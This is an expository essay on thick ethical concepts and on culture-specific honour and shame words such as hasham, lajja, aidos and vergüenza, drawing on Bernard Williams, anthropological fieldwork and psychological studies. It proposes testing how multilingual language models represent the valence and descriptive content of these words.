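# Honour, Shame and Other Culture-Specific Thick Concepts in Multilingual Language Models

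## Thick concepts and the question of whether evaluation is shared across languages

The Arabic word *hasham* expresses a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod reports in *Veiled Sentiments* (1986), her study of the Awlad 'Ali Bedouin of Egypt's Western Desert, that some form of the word came up in conversation almost every day. The leading dictionary of modern standard Arabic translates words from its root as modesty, shame or shyness, but Abu-Lughod warns against settling on any of these. Among the Awlad 'Ali, the word covers both the discomfort of being in front of someone more powerful and the conduct that goes with it, such as lowering the eyes or not smoking in that person's presence. Saying that a woman shows *hasham* is always a compliment. English has no single word for all of this, since "shame" is not a compliment and "modesty"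 implies hardly any discomfort.

Many words for honour, shame and chastity are hard to translate in this way. According to *lajjA in Indian Psychology*, the Sanskrit and Hindi word *lajja* combines guilt and shame, which Western psychology has treated as separate. Multilingual language models represent all these words internally, and researchers can compare these representations. For example, they can check whether two words from different languages are at the same point on a scale from good to bad even though they describe different things.

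The label "thick concept" comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced it in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate with little description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, someone who calls an act bad has told us next to nothing about what the act was, whereas a selfish act has to involve a person putting herself ahead of others to some degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* uses courage: a man who calls Jane courageous praises her and also describes her as willing to face risk. Willingness to face risk belongs to the descriptive content of "courageous", meaning what must be the case, apart from any approval or disapproval, for the word to apply. The praise is its evaluation, the approval or disapproval that a word conveys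 about what it applies to. (Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation is part of the word's meaning or only comes along with its use. The definition is neutral on that.)

Separability is the thesis that a thick concept splits into an evaluative part and an independent descriptive part. Some pairs of English words seem to support it. "Innocent" and "naive", for example, describe much the same condition, but only "innocent" is complimentary. Whether the thesis holds in general is disputed. One can still talk about a thick concept's descriptive content without accepting separability. For instance, one can ask what has to be true of courageous people without assuming that the answer, with the praise removed, would be enough to identify them.

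A word's extension is the set of cases it correctly applies to. When a guest of the Awlad 'Ali stops eating, her hostess asks whether she is *mithashma*, an adjective from the same root as *hasham*. A guest who holds back out of reserve is within the adjective's extension, but few English speakers would call her ashamed. Extension is easier to observe than descriptive content because a patient outsider can collect cases, but two words with the same extension can still differ in descriptive content. For example, "water" and "H2O" apply to the same stuff, but people used the word "water" for centuries before they knew about hydrogen.

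### Two things that "valence" can mean

Psychologists and computer scientists usually measure valence, how positive or negative a word is, rather than evaluation in the philosophers' sense. They get it from people's ratings or estimate it from a model. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, defines valence as "the pleasantness of the stimulus", following work on word ratings from the 1950s. In the ratings it prints, "courageous" scores 8.0 for valence and "heartbreak" scores 2.5.

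Pleasantness ratings are an adequate measure of evaluation for "heartbreak", since nobody thinks the heartbroken have done anything wrong. Ratings of shame words are harder to interpret. Being ashamed is unpleasant, so "shame" should score low on a pleasantness scale. But English speakers use "shameless" to criticise people who cannot feel shame when they should, so the capacity for shame should score high on a scale of approval. People also condemn deeds by calling them shameful. A low score for "shame" could therefore reflect the pain of the feeling or disapproval of the deed, and neither would show whether speakers approve of the capacity to feel shame.

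Emotion researchers have noted that how an emotion feels can differ from how it is judged. Walle and Dukes (2023), in *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence*, point out that people typically report shame as negative, yet those who lack it when it is called for risk stigma. Conversely, they note that schadenfreude may feel good and be morally wrong. Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013), in *Levels of Valence*, count pleasantness and moral goodness as two of at least five types of valence, and they allow that these types can conflict in a single experience. Colombetti (2005), in *Appraising Valence*, objects more generally to conflating the valence of an emotion with the valence of its various aspects.

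Researchers do not agree on what "valence" means. When Walle and Dukes asked 175 of them to choose one of five definitions, 79% picked "a subjective feeling of good or bad". But when they rated each definition from 0 to 100, they gave an average of about 40 both to valence as fit with one's goals and to valence as a tendency to approach or avoid something. If specialists mix these meanings, volunteers who rate words as positive or negative presumably do too.

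Two communities could agree that shame hurts but disagree about whether a good person feels it often. In *Eyes of the Others*, Roettger Roessler quotes a young Indonesian who explained that he had "forgotten" to feel *malu* (shame) continuously, and she treats this as the loss of a learned competence. Many English speakers would probably see it as a change for the better. A pleasantness rating would miss this disagreement and make the two words look alike. Similar valence is therefore weak evidence of shared evaluation until it is shown to reflect more than shared unpleasantness. Honour words pose less of a problem, because being honoured is mostly both pleasant and approved of.

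### How a language model represents a word

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are good. A multilingual model is trained on text from many languages and uses the same parameters for all of them.

Such a program has to turn words into numbers, and the way it does so rests on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis: words that turn up in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. The simplest version only involves counting. Jurafsky and Martin count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near some other words in Wikipedia, which gives each of those words a list of three numbers:

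| Word | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

A list of numbers like this is a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow from the origin to a point in space. A vector that represents a word is an embedding. To compare two embeddings, researchers usually take the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

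cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides out the lengths of the arrows, so that common words do not look similar to everything just because their counts are large. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. "Information" scores 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

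Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which a program learns instead of counting, and no single number has an obvious meaning. Older systems store one fixed embedding per word. A modern language model starts with a stored embedding, then uses the surrounding text to recompute the vector at each layer, or successive step of its calculation. These recomputed vectors are the model's hidden states. The hidden state for "shame" can therefore differ between "what a shame" and "she died of shame", which helps when studying words with several shades of meaning.

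Cosine similarity combines every respect in which two words are alike. To look at one respect alone, researchers use a direction. A simple way to get a valence direction is to average the vectors of many words that people rate as positive and subtract the average for many words they rate as negative. The direction runs from negative to positive, and a word's position along it serves as its valence in the model. Because a positive rating can reflect pleasantness or approval, what the direction measures depends on the words used to build it. One built from "sunshine" and "toothache" will track pleasantness, while one built from "kind" and "treacherous" should come closer to approval.

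Two words can have the same position along a valence direction even when their vectors have low cosine similarity. Suppose a model represented each word with only two numbers, the first of which was its valence. If English "shame" were (−3, 4) and its counterpart in another language were (−3, −4), both words would have a valence of −3, but their cosine similarity would be (9 − 16) / 25, or −0.28.

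This would be of little use if a model represented each language separately. Training doesn't force a model to connect its languages, since the text need not include translations or mark words as equivalent. But words appear in similar contexts across languages. The word for "mother", for example, appears near the words for "children" and "birth" in each language, and it is more efficient for a model with one set of parameters to reuse what it has learned. Names, numerals and borrowed words also provide some fixed points. An early sign that models connect languages in this way came from mBERT, a multilingual model that researchers could train on a task in one language and then use for the same task in another. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that mBERT had never been trained on parallel texts.

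*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) uses the term "language-agnostic" for representations that encode a meaning independently of the language. A set of these representations forms a shared concept space. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises a proposal that a model maps the input language into this space, processes the content there, and then maps the result into the output language. Representations can be shared to varying degrees, and *Double Trouble* (2026) cautions that common parameters do not make representations fully language-neutral.

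### The hypothesis and its four possible outcomes

The hypothesis is that counterparts of honour and shame terms in different languages have similar valence but different descriptive content. Word ratings and fieldwork can test whether this is true of people. For models, the hypothesis is that the counterparts' representations lie close together along a valence direction but differ in the parts that carry descriptive content. This could be true of models but false of people, for instance if a model were trained mostly on English text and its representations of words in other languages reflected English attitudes.

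Valence and descriptive content can each match or fail to match, so a pair of words can come out in four ways.

| Valence | Descriptive content | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| shared | shared | English "cruel" and German *grausam*: speakers use both to condemn the willing infliction of suffering |
| shared | different | *Hasham* and English "modesty": both serve as praise, *hasham* for deference to people of higher standing and "modesty" mainly for not boasting |
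| different | shared | English "submissive" and an imaginary word that praises a wife for the same habit of never contradicting her husband |
| different | different | *Hasham* as praise for a woman's conduct, and English "shame" as the name of a painful feeling about having done wrong |

Only the second row fits the hypothesis. *Hasham* appears in two rows because the outcome depends on which English word it is compared with, so taking word pairs from a dictionary partly determines a study's result in advance. The rows also describe extreme cases, whereas real pairs will share some valence and some description. "Similar" and "different" therefore have to be measured against a baseline, such as the distance in a model between the words for "good" in the same two languages.

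Descriptive content is harder to test than evaluation. Removing the valence from a word's vector leaves grammar, formality and traces of the word's language alongside the descriptive content. Two words with identical descriptive content could still look different for those reasons alone, which would wrongly appear to support the hypothesis.

Williams held that thick concepts belong to particular ethical cultures, and that to predict how insiders will use one, an outsider must at least imaginatively understand its evaluative point. A finding that only valence is shared across languages would seem to fit his view, since the descriptive content of honour and shame would then be as local as he thought. But it would also suggest that a model can represent evaluation separately from description, which is harder to reconcile with his doubts that the two can be separated.

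## Williams on thick concepts and the cultures they belong to

Williams took up thick concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* while asking whether ethics can be objective. He thought that scientists can hope to agree because their beliefs are true, and that people who disagree about ethics can't hope for agreement of this kind. Thick concepts complicated this contrast, since someone who calls a man a coward can be plainly right or wrong. Williams explained how this is possible by tying thick concepts to the communities that use them.

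### Guided by the world and guiding action

Williams calls thick concepts world-guided because whether they apply depends on the facts. People who have learned one largely agree on how to apply it to new cases, often without discussion. In *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, Moore (2003) gives the example of infidelity. An accuser has to withdraw the charge on learning that the accused broke no agreement. Thick concepts are also action-guiding. If an act would be cowardly, that is a reason not to do it, though other reasons may outweigh it. Williams thought that thin concepts such as "right" guide action without being world-guided. Moral realists, who believe there are moral facts, presumably disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

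Richard Hare, Williams's former tutor at Oxford according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), had a simple explanation of how one concept can both describe and evaluate. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* gives his formula roughly as follows: to call something X is to say that it has the descriptive qualities A, B and C, and to express approval or disapproval of it because of them. The description alone decides which cases the word covers, and the attitude is, in Williams's image, like a flag attached to it. If Hare was right, any thick word could have a neutral counterpart that covered exactly the same cases without praising or criticising them.

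Williams denied that such twins need exist. He credited the point to McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, though he added that he had first heard the underlying idea in a seminar in the 1950s, from Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. John McDowell developed the argument in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it in two premises:

1. If a thick concept consists of an attitude plus a neutral description with the same extension, then someone could learn which cases the word covers without understanding the attitude.
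2. Nobody could do that. A person with no grasp of the word's evaluative point would go wrong on new cases.

It follows that thick concepts do not consist of those two parts.

Someone who learned "cruel" only from a list of examples, with every hint of disapproval removed, would misapply the word. The list might include a beating, a long silence at dinner and a polite remark about an old failure. These have little in common as behaviour, and plenty of silences and polite remarks are not cruel. People who mind about suffering can see what unites the examples and extend the word to new cases, but this learner has only their surface features to go on. Williams holds, however, that a learner need only grasp the community's values in imagination, not share them.

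The argument has a gap. All cases of cruelty could share a neutral pattern that no speaker can state, just as all water was H2O before anyone knew it. A patient outsider might then learn the pattern by observation. To rule this out, McDowell needs the stronger claim, which philosophers call shapelessness, that the cases a thick word covers have no real similarity that one could recognise without evaluating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to our poor record of defining thick words in neutral terms. That is some evidence against neutral definitions, but weaker evidence for shapelessness, since people are bad at defining many words they use well.

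### Separability without neutral twins

One can deny that a thick concept has a neutral equivalent and still hold that it combines description and evaluation. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, do this by leaving the description incomplete. On their analysis, to call a distribution just is to say that it is good and that it has certain properties, concerning how things are shared out, that make any distribution with them good. The meaning of "just" does not specify these properties. Similarly, "chaste" might mean something like "good because of certain features of a person's sexual restraint, which make anyone who has them good". An outsider could know this and still not know whether a faithful wife counts as chaste or only a virgin does. To find out, the outsider would have to learn which kinds of restraint the community admires.

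Elstein and Hurka propose a second pattern for many virtue and vice words, in which the description itself contains a further evaluation. A courageous act, for example, is good because someone accepts harm, or a risk of harm, for the sake of goods that outweigh it. One therefore needs a view about which goals are worth the risk to say what type of act the word describes.

Both analyses explain why McDowell's outsider would go wrong without treating the concept as an indivisible whole. Simon Blackburn expresses this idea by saying that evaluation drives extension, and Allan Gibbard has argued along similar lines. If Elstein and Hurka are right, two words could convey the same approval and concern the same general type of conduct, yet cover different cases because the two communities admire different things. So a difference in extension between honour words in two languages does not by itself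 favour Williams over Elstein and Hurka.

Blackburn also has an ethical reason for separating the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept. He argues that men who call a grown woman "cute" admire her for seeming infantile and unthreatening, and that critics of this attitude need to be able to describe what the men are responding to without sharing their admiration. Those who reject separability can reasonably reply that "cute" implies a rough description of this kind, but not one that fixes exactly who counts as cute.

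Pekka Väyrynen takes a different view in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013). He holds that the praise or criticism lies outside a thick word's meaning, and that speakers convey it by using the word, somewhat as a guest who says "it's getting late" can convey a wish to leave. Part of his evidence is how people treat words they object to. Someone who sees nothing admirable in sexual restraint will be reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, but also to say that she isn't, to ask whether she is, or to say that she might be. The last three don't imply that she is chaste, so if the approval were simply part of what one asserts in calling her chaste, the objector should have no reason to avoid them.

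The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys replies from defenders of evaluative meaning. Matti Eklund suggests that approval is part of the meaning of "chaste" and that anyone who uses the word also signals agreement with that approval. Only the signal would then remain when the word is used in a question or denial. Another reply is that it sounds contradictory to call an act cruel but in no way bad for being cruel, and the simplest explanation is that badness is part of what "cruel" means.

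Some words can even switch between praise and criticism. "Frugal" is usually praise, but Blackburn points out that it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to dispense hospitality. Hare imagined people who found an act fun precisely because it was cruel. Such cases fit easily with Väyrynen's view, but they do not prove it, since speakers can always use a word to convey something other than what it means. They also make valence harder to measure, because a single score for a word may average over positive and negative uses.

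### The outside observer

Williams's observer is a sympathetic outsider who understands a community's concept without making it his own. He can report how the community uses the concept, anticipate new uses, and even take part in discussions of whether it applies. Williams compares this to studying another people's religion or belief in witchcraft.

This raises a puzzle about truth. Suppose F is one of the community's thick concepts, and the headman says a certain boy is F. If the observer agrees that the headman's statement is true, it seems he should be willing to say "the boy is F" himself. But he isn't, because F is not one of his concepts. So perhaps he should not call the statement true.

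Williams imagines a school where the slang name for one of the buildings is "Weeds" and only pupils may use that name. An outsider cannot properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but he can say that a pupil who said so was telling the truth. Williams sees thick concepts as a deeper case of the same thing. A person has to belong to a culture to speak in a certain way, but outsiders can recognise that what its members say is true.

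Moore thinks the slang example makes this look too easy. An outsider can always say where Robertson is by using another name for the building, whereas Williams denies that thick concepts have neutral equivalents. Moore prefers a comparison with tense. Before 1969, people knew that no one had ever walked on the moon. People today can see that this was knowledge, but can no longer express it in the same words. The obvious substitute, "before 1969 no one had ever walked on the moon", adds a year that was not part of the earlier judgement. Moore admits that the comparison is imperfect, because people today can still make the old judgement, although it would now be false, whereas someone who has lost a thick concept cannot make the judgement at all.

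### Ethical knowledge in a society that does not reflect

Williams imagines a "hypertraditional" society to find out whether people can know things by using thick concepts. This society is as homogeneous and unreflective as possible. Its members all use the same thick concepts and never ask whether they should.

Williams takes knowledge to be belief that is true, and not by accident. Someone who looks at a die and sees a six knows that it has come up six, because if it had come up four, they would have believed that instead. Members of the hypertraditional society can meet this condition, because they withdraw a judgement when they find that the circumstances are not what they had supposed, and make another that fits better.

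But an outsider might doubt that their judgements are ever true, and compare them to claims about magic, which imply false things about cause and effect however carefully people follow the local rules for making them. If calling the boy F implies that it is right to treat him in a certain way, and the outsider thinks that treatment is wrong, then the outsider should conclude that the judgement is false.

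Williams says that whether a society's ethical judgements imply answers to questions that nobody in it has raised depends on how one sees the society. An objectivist sees its members as trying, in their local way, to find out the truth about values. Their judgements would then have general implications, which would probably not survive scrutiny, and the members would have little or no ethical knowledge. Williams prefers to see the judgements as part of a way of living, which does not answer such questions. In that case the members do know things about the people and events around them, but not whether theirs are the right concepts to use.

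### How reflection could destroy knowledge

Williams concludes from this that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. Moore calls this one of Williams's most notorious doctrines and lists Blackburn, McDowell, Hilary Putnam and J. E. J. Altham among those who disagree with it. Moore himself argued against it in 1991 but later defended part of it.

The argument starts from the claim that members of an unreflective society have ethical knowledge. Philosophers who think that thick concepts depend on thin ones can dispute this. If applying a thick concept F to an act partly means calling the act good, the judgement is true only if the act is good, and careful use of the local criteria does not guarantee that. Williams answers that very general judgements, such as that something is good or right, are a product of reflection. Members of the unreflective society have not made any such judgement,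 so their use of F cannot depend on one.

Williams then claims that reflection tends to drive thick concepts out of use. People who ask whether the character traits they admire deserve admiration may lose the outlook that gave a concept its point. Moore quotes Williams's example of chastity, a concept that Williams thought modern societies had given up or drifted away from. One reply is that people can reject the outlook and keep the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they might turn a word of praise into a criticism, or stop using it because it no longer helps describe their lives, and still understand how it works.

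Moore partly agrees with Williams here. He compares thick concepts with those of Euclid's geometry. Physical space has turned out not to be Euclidean, but mathematicians can still use Euclid's concepts in pure theory, so nobody has lost the knowledge that goes with them. Thick concepts have no purely theoretical use, because applying one means taking on practical commitments, which requires confidence in the concept. If people drew a distinction because they thought it matched a genetic difference, and then discovered that there was no such difference, it is hard to see how they could go back to drawing it. But Moore is not sure what kind of impossibility this is, and he is more sceptical about this part of the doctrine than about the rest.

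The disagreement may be partly verbal. Many people who would never sincerely call anyone chaste could say which characters in a Victorian novel the narrator would call chaste. Williams would say that these people are in the position of the outside observer, and his critics would say that they still have the concept, but both sides would predict the same answers from them.

The argument also depends on the claim that reflection does not replace the knowledge it removes with more of the same kind. Reflective questions use general concepts such as "right", which Williams thought were not world-guided, and he saw no hope that the truth of an answer would bring people to agree on it. A moral realist would deny this. Williams accepted that facts about human nature might show one kind of life to be best for human beings, though he doubted that they would. Even if they did, he thought, people would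 learn only which thick concepts were best to use, and judgements made with those concepts would already have been true or false.

Moore finds a further objection in Williams's own earlier book on Descartes. Williams argued there that knowledge is of what is there anyway, so when two people both have knowledge but judge differently, there must be some coherent account of how their judgements are related. Giving that account involves reflection, so it seems that anything that deserves to be called knowledge has to survive reflection. Moore replies that the account only has to acknowledge what each person knows. One can do that without sharing the knowledge, much as one can mention a word without using it.

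Even if the argument works, its conclusion is narrower than the slogan suggests. Williams says that people who have lost a concept can no longer form beliefs that use it, and that they come to see their earlier beliefs as an outside observer would. He does not say that those earlier beliefs become false, or that people never knew them.

### Real and notional confrontations

If thick concepts belong to ways of living, people who live one way may not be able to call another way wrong. Williams thought that this depends on whether the confrontation between the two is real or notional. A confrontation is real if a group of people could live by either outlook without deceiving themselves or losing their grip on reality. It is notional if people know about both outlooks but at least one is no longer open to anyone. For example, nobody can now live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai. Williams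 suggested that words such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" may be out of place when people judge an outlook that is distant in this way, and he called this the relativism of distance.

Williams meant his relativism of distance to apply only to whole outlooks. One can still call an individual samurai brave or cruel, but only by considering him apart from the society he lived in. Williams also thought that justice might be an exception, because past ideas of justice still have a claim on modern people.

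On Williams's view, present-day cultures can still judge one another. He held that every confrontation between living cultures is now a real one, and *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020) notes that his relativism applies across history and not between contemporary cultures. Williams also warned against imagining cultures as self-contained, since they constantly meet and borrow from each other. People can condemn what falls under a concept without sharing that concept. Those who reject human sacrifice may understand the ritual quite differently from those who perform it, but they can see that it is the deliberate killing of a captive, which is enough to horrify them.

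### *Aidos*, a shame word from a distant culture

In his later book *Shame and Necessity* (1993), a study of Greek ethical ideas, Williams examines in detail the concept of *aidos*, which translators usually render as "shame". He says the basic experience is being seen by the wrong people in the wrong condition. A related word, *aidoia*, is a standard Greek term for the genitals, and Odysseus is ashamed to be naked in front of Nausikaa's companions.

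In Homer, *aidos* covers much more than this. It can be Nausikaa's embarrassment at raising the subject of marriage with her father. It can also be a battle cry, as when Ajax urges his companions to feel *aidos* because more men survive among those who feel it. Hector feels it at the thought that some lesser man will say he ruined his people by trusting in his own strength.

Like English "shame", *aidos* is unpleasant to feel but bad to lack. Homer repeatedly calls the suitors who misbehave in Odysseus's house *anaideis*, "shameless".

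The response to someone who violates *aidos* is *nemesis*, which ranges from shock and contempt to righteous anger. Williams stresses that people in Homer feel both emotions on behalf of others as well as themselves. He uses this against the classicist A. H. Adkins's view that Homeric heroes cared mostly about their own success. He also argues that *aidos* is more than a fear of being found out. Nausikaa worries about what people will say if they see her with a handsome stranger, but she adds that she herself would think badly of a girl who behaved like that. She has adopted the neighbours' standard as her own. In Williams's terms, she has an "internalised other", an imagined onlooker whose reactions she respects.

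Throughout this discussion Williams uses the English word "shame" both to translate the Greek and in its ordinary modern sense. He thinks it significant that the word still makes sense when used in both ways. If modern shame were nothing like *aidos*, the translated passages would not sound so familiar.

*Aidos* only partly overlaps with "shame", however, because English speakers also have the word "guilt", for which the Greeks had no direct equivalent. On Williams's account, what makes a person feel ashamed typically draws contempt or avoidance from others, while what makes a person feel guilty draws anger and calls for reparation. But *nemesis* includes anger, and Homer's characters also make amends and forgive, so *aidos* and related Greek words must cover something like guilt too.

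Williams argues that what people's ethical emotions are depends in large part on what they take them to be. On his view, a reaction that people do not recognise separately as guilt is not simply guilt, and shame is not the same when it has no guilt to contrast with. The Greeks, who had no separate word for guilt, therefore did not just feel guilt without naming it. If he is right, finding out how *aidos* differs from "shame" also requires looking at the neighbouring words in each language.

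When translating Greek ethical terms, Williams had reason to look for overlap with modern ones. The Stanford entry on him explains that he believed modern people's deepest convictions are closer to Greek ethical thought than they realise. *Williams's Defense of Shame as a Moral Emotion* describes part of his strategy as using Greek patterns to redraw the map of modern emotions. *Shame and the Ethical in Williams* finds a tension between what he takes shame to be in essence and the ethical role he gives it. Another reader of Homer might find *aidos* stranger than he did, but could check his case for the overlap against the particular passages it rests on.

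### What to expect of words in different languages

These positions lead to different expectations about how people use thick words.

- If thick concepts are world-guided, members of one community should mostly agree about whether a thick word fits a new case, and they should take it back when the facts turn out otherwise.
- If thick concepts belong to particular ethical cultures, dictionary equivalents for honour and shame should often cover different cases, especially where the ways of living differ most.
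- McDowell's argument implies that an outsider with only a neutral definition will misapply the word, and will do better after learning its evaluative point. Elstein and Hurka would expect the same, so this could count against Hare's analysis but not against theirs.
- An observer who understands a community without sharing its values should predict its usage well, but will tend to say "what they call *hasham*" and avoid using the word in his own voice.
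- On Väyrynen's view, the approval or disapproval that a word conveys could change from one setting to another while its extension stays the same.
- Where people have come to question an outlook, its thick words should drop out of sincere use, with thin words such as "wrong" taking over some of their work.
- The relativism of distance implies very little about living languages. It would lead one to expect modern readers to hesitate before calling Homeric society as a whole right or wrong.
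- If *aidos* is typical, translations of shame words should work in many passages and break down in identifiable places, such as where one language has two words and the other has one.

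## What honour and shame words mean in different cultures

Anthropologists and psychologists have studied many honour and shame words in living languages by asking speakers what a word covers and watching them use it, whereas readers of Homer can only compare passages. These studies show what each word applies to, who can have the quality it names, and whether others think better or worse of a person for having it.

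### *Hasham* and the people one owes it to

Whether an Awlad 'Ali Bedouin shows *hasham* depends on who else is present. According to Abu-Lughod, a young man feels it in front of his father, his father's male relatives of the same generation and his older brothers. Clients, who depend on a stronger family, feel it in front of their patrons. Women feel it in front of most older men, but not in front of a male client, however old he is. When a new bride joined the community where Abu-Lughod lived, one of her first questions was who showed *hasham* to whom, because the answers would tell her who ranked above whom. In English, asking who is ashamed in front of whom would sound like a question about scandals rather than rank.

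The Awlad 'Ali admire deference only if it is voluntary. They pity, and look down a little on, a wife who obeys because she has no male relatives to support her if she left. Abu-Lughod therefore calls *hasham* the honour of the weak. People who cannot be independent can keep some dignity in a society that prizes autonomy by choosing to defer before anyone makes them.

Girls need more *hasham* than boys. Mothers scold both boys and girls for lacking it, but they believe that too much discipline makes boys fearful. One old woman told Abu-Lughod, "The more willful the boy, the better." Wilfulness in a girl is officially a fault. But even the women who teach *hasham* have mixed feelings about it. When some older women discussed the camp's adolescent girls, they agreed that only the three most assertive were worth anything.

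### *Lajja* in Orissa and Bengal

In "Kali's Tongue" (1994), Usha Menon and Richard Shweder studied *lajja* in Orissa (now Odisha), a state in eastern India. They asked local people about a well-known image of the goddess Kali standing on her husband Shiva with her tongue out. Many explained that Kali had been rampaging, realised she had stepped on Shiva, and bit her tongue in *lajja*, though a foreigner might take the tongue for a sign of rage. In the local story, *lajja* stops a destructive force, and people in Orissa regard it as a virtue, above all in women.

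Menon and Shweder also asked participants which of three emotions, shame (*lajja* for the Indian participants), anger or happiness, was most unlike the other two. Americans tended to pick happiness and Indians tended to pick anger. Kollareth, Fernandez-Dols and Russell (2018), in *Shame as a Culture-Specific Emotion Concept*, summarise the result as Americans grouping shame with a negative emotion and Indians grouping it with a positive one.

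This is probably the best-known evidence that cultures evaluate shame differently, but it is less direct than it looks, because people can sort the three emotions by different criteria. The Americans seem to have sorted them by how they feel, which leaves happiness on its own. The Indians seem to have sorted them by how they affect social life, which leaves anger on its own because it is destructive. A person who finds *lajja* both unpleasant and admirable could give either answer. So the task suggests that approval is prominent in how people in Orissa think about *lajja*. It doesn't show that they enjoy feeling it, or that Americans would disapprove of a capacity for shame if asked.

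The word also has a wide range of meanings in neighbouring Bengal. In *Emotion without a Word*, Mukherjee and Das (2018) give three Bengali sentences with a native speaker's English translations. In the first, a boy falsely accused of theft hangs his head in *lajja*, which the translator rendered as "shame". In the second, a girl turns red with *lajja* at the mention of marriage, and the translator wrote only that she "went crimson". In the third, *lajja* is praised as a woman's finery. The translator settled on "coyness" with reservations, because coyness can be faked.

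Mukherjee and Das also compared Bengali literary works with their English translations. The translators used only three English words for *lajja*, but a large and inconsistent set for *obhiman*, a kind of hurt anger at someone close. So *lajja* overlaps with some English concepts, but translating it as "shame" in one sentence and "coyness" in another also changes how favourable the English sounds.

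Not everyone approves of *lajja*. *Rethinking Lajjā* (2025) describes it as a moral compass in South Asian traditions, but notes that it weighs more heavily on women and that feminists have criticised it. A feminist critic and her grandmother might agree on which behaviour shows *lajja* but disagree about whether *lajja* is good.

### Many Chinese words where English has two

In a 2004 study, Jin Li, Lianqin Wang and Kurt Fischer used a dictionary and native speakers to collect 113 Chinese terms related to shame, then asked other native speakers to sort them by similarity. A cluster analysis, which groups items that people often put together, produced two large families of shame terms. One contained self-focused states, including guilt and losing face. The other contained reactions to shame focused on other people, including disgrace, shamelessness and embarrassment. Liu and Giner-Sorolla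 (2023), in *Social-functional characteristics of Chinese terms translated as "shame" or "guilt"*, object that many of the 113 items were proverbs or figures of speech, so the result may not hold for ordinary emotion words.

Liu and Giner-Sorolla chose eight common words that dictionaries translate as "shame" or "guilt". They asked 40 Chinese students at an English university to recall or imagine an occasion for each word, rate the occasion and say what they felt like doing. Words that dictionaries translate as "shame" turned out to name quite different experiences:

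- *Bu hao yi si* is mild, with an average intensity of 2.3 out of 10. A typical cause is doing something inappropriate in front of strangers or acquaintances, so it resembles English embarrassment.
- *Diu lian*, literally "losing face", follows a public failure, especially in front of one's peers.
- *Can kui* can come from comparing oneself with others, for instance when a student plays video games while classmates work hard.
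- *Xiu chi* is the most intense, at 8.2 out of 10, and concerns serious moral wrongs.

When the researchers clustered the words by these ratings, *can kui* and another "shame" word, *xiu kui*, were grouped with the guilt words. In a second study, 83 English speakers responded to scenarios based on these profiles, and their answers supported treating some of the Chinese words as equivalent to "shame" or "guilt". *Understanding Shame and Guilt in Chinese Culture*, another study of experiences that Mandarin speakers recalled, favours three clusters over two. The number of clusters depends on which words and ratings are analysed, so neither result settles how many shame concepts Chinese speakers have. But a researcher who needs "the Chinese word for shame" has to choose among several, and the choice will affect the results.

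Psychologists writing about Western countries often link shame with wanting to hide. The Chinese students seldom reported this. It was most common for *diu lian* and *xiu chi*, but even there it made up less than a fifth of responses. For *can kui* and *diu lian*, the most frequent response was to try to improve (47% and 44%). Liu and Giner-Sorolla connect this with Confucian ethics, in which a sense of shame helps people to examine and cultivate themselves. The Confucian philosopher Mencius held that righteousness grows from the feeling of shame and dislike. *Civilizing Humans with Shame* describes how early Confucians used rituals, titles and punishments to make shame promote cooperation. Liu and Giner-Sorolla also cite Western studies in which shame led people to repair their image or help others, so one shouldn't exaggerate the contrast with the West.

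People whose language has fewer words for shame can still tell different kinds apart. Liu and Giner-Sorolla describe a study in which Americans rated nine scenarios meant to capture five Chinese forms of shame. The Americans could distinguish the five forms, although English has no separate names for them. However, nobody had checked with Chinese speakers that the scenarios matched the forms, so the Americans may have noticed distinctions other than the Chinese ones.

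### *Vergüenza*, *nanakedu* and moral failure

The participants in these Chinese studies mostly supplied their own examples. Kollareth and colleagues made a stricter comparison of English "shame", Spanish *vergüenza* and *nanakedu*, from the south Indian language Malayalam. They gave 36 students in each language the same six stories. In the three non-moral stories, the main character ruins a violin recital, wears casual clothes to a formal party or belches audibly in a meeting. In the three moral ones, he cheats a client, refuses money to his best friend in an emergency or steals jewellery. The students rated how strongly he would feel each emotion, from 0 to 7.

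| Word | Non-moral stories | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| English "shame" | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Spanish *vergüenza* | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Malayalam *nanakedu* | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| English "guilt" | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Spanish *culpa* | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Malayalam *kuttabodham* | 1.0 | 4.5 |

All three guilt words apply mainly to the moral stories. Among the shame words, only the English one applies about equally to both kinds of story. A second experiment, with 120 new students and eleven moral stories, gave similar results: 4.4 for "shame", 2.8 for *vergüenza* and 2.1 for *nanakedu*. English speakers who thought a character would feel guilt also tended to think he would feel shame (average correlation 0.60), but the link was weak in Spanish (0.16) and absent in Malayalam (−0.11).

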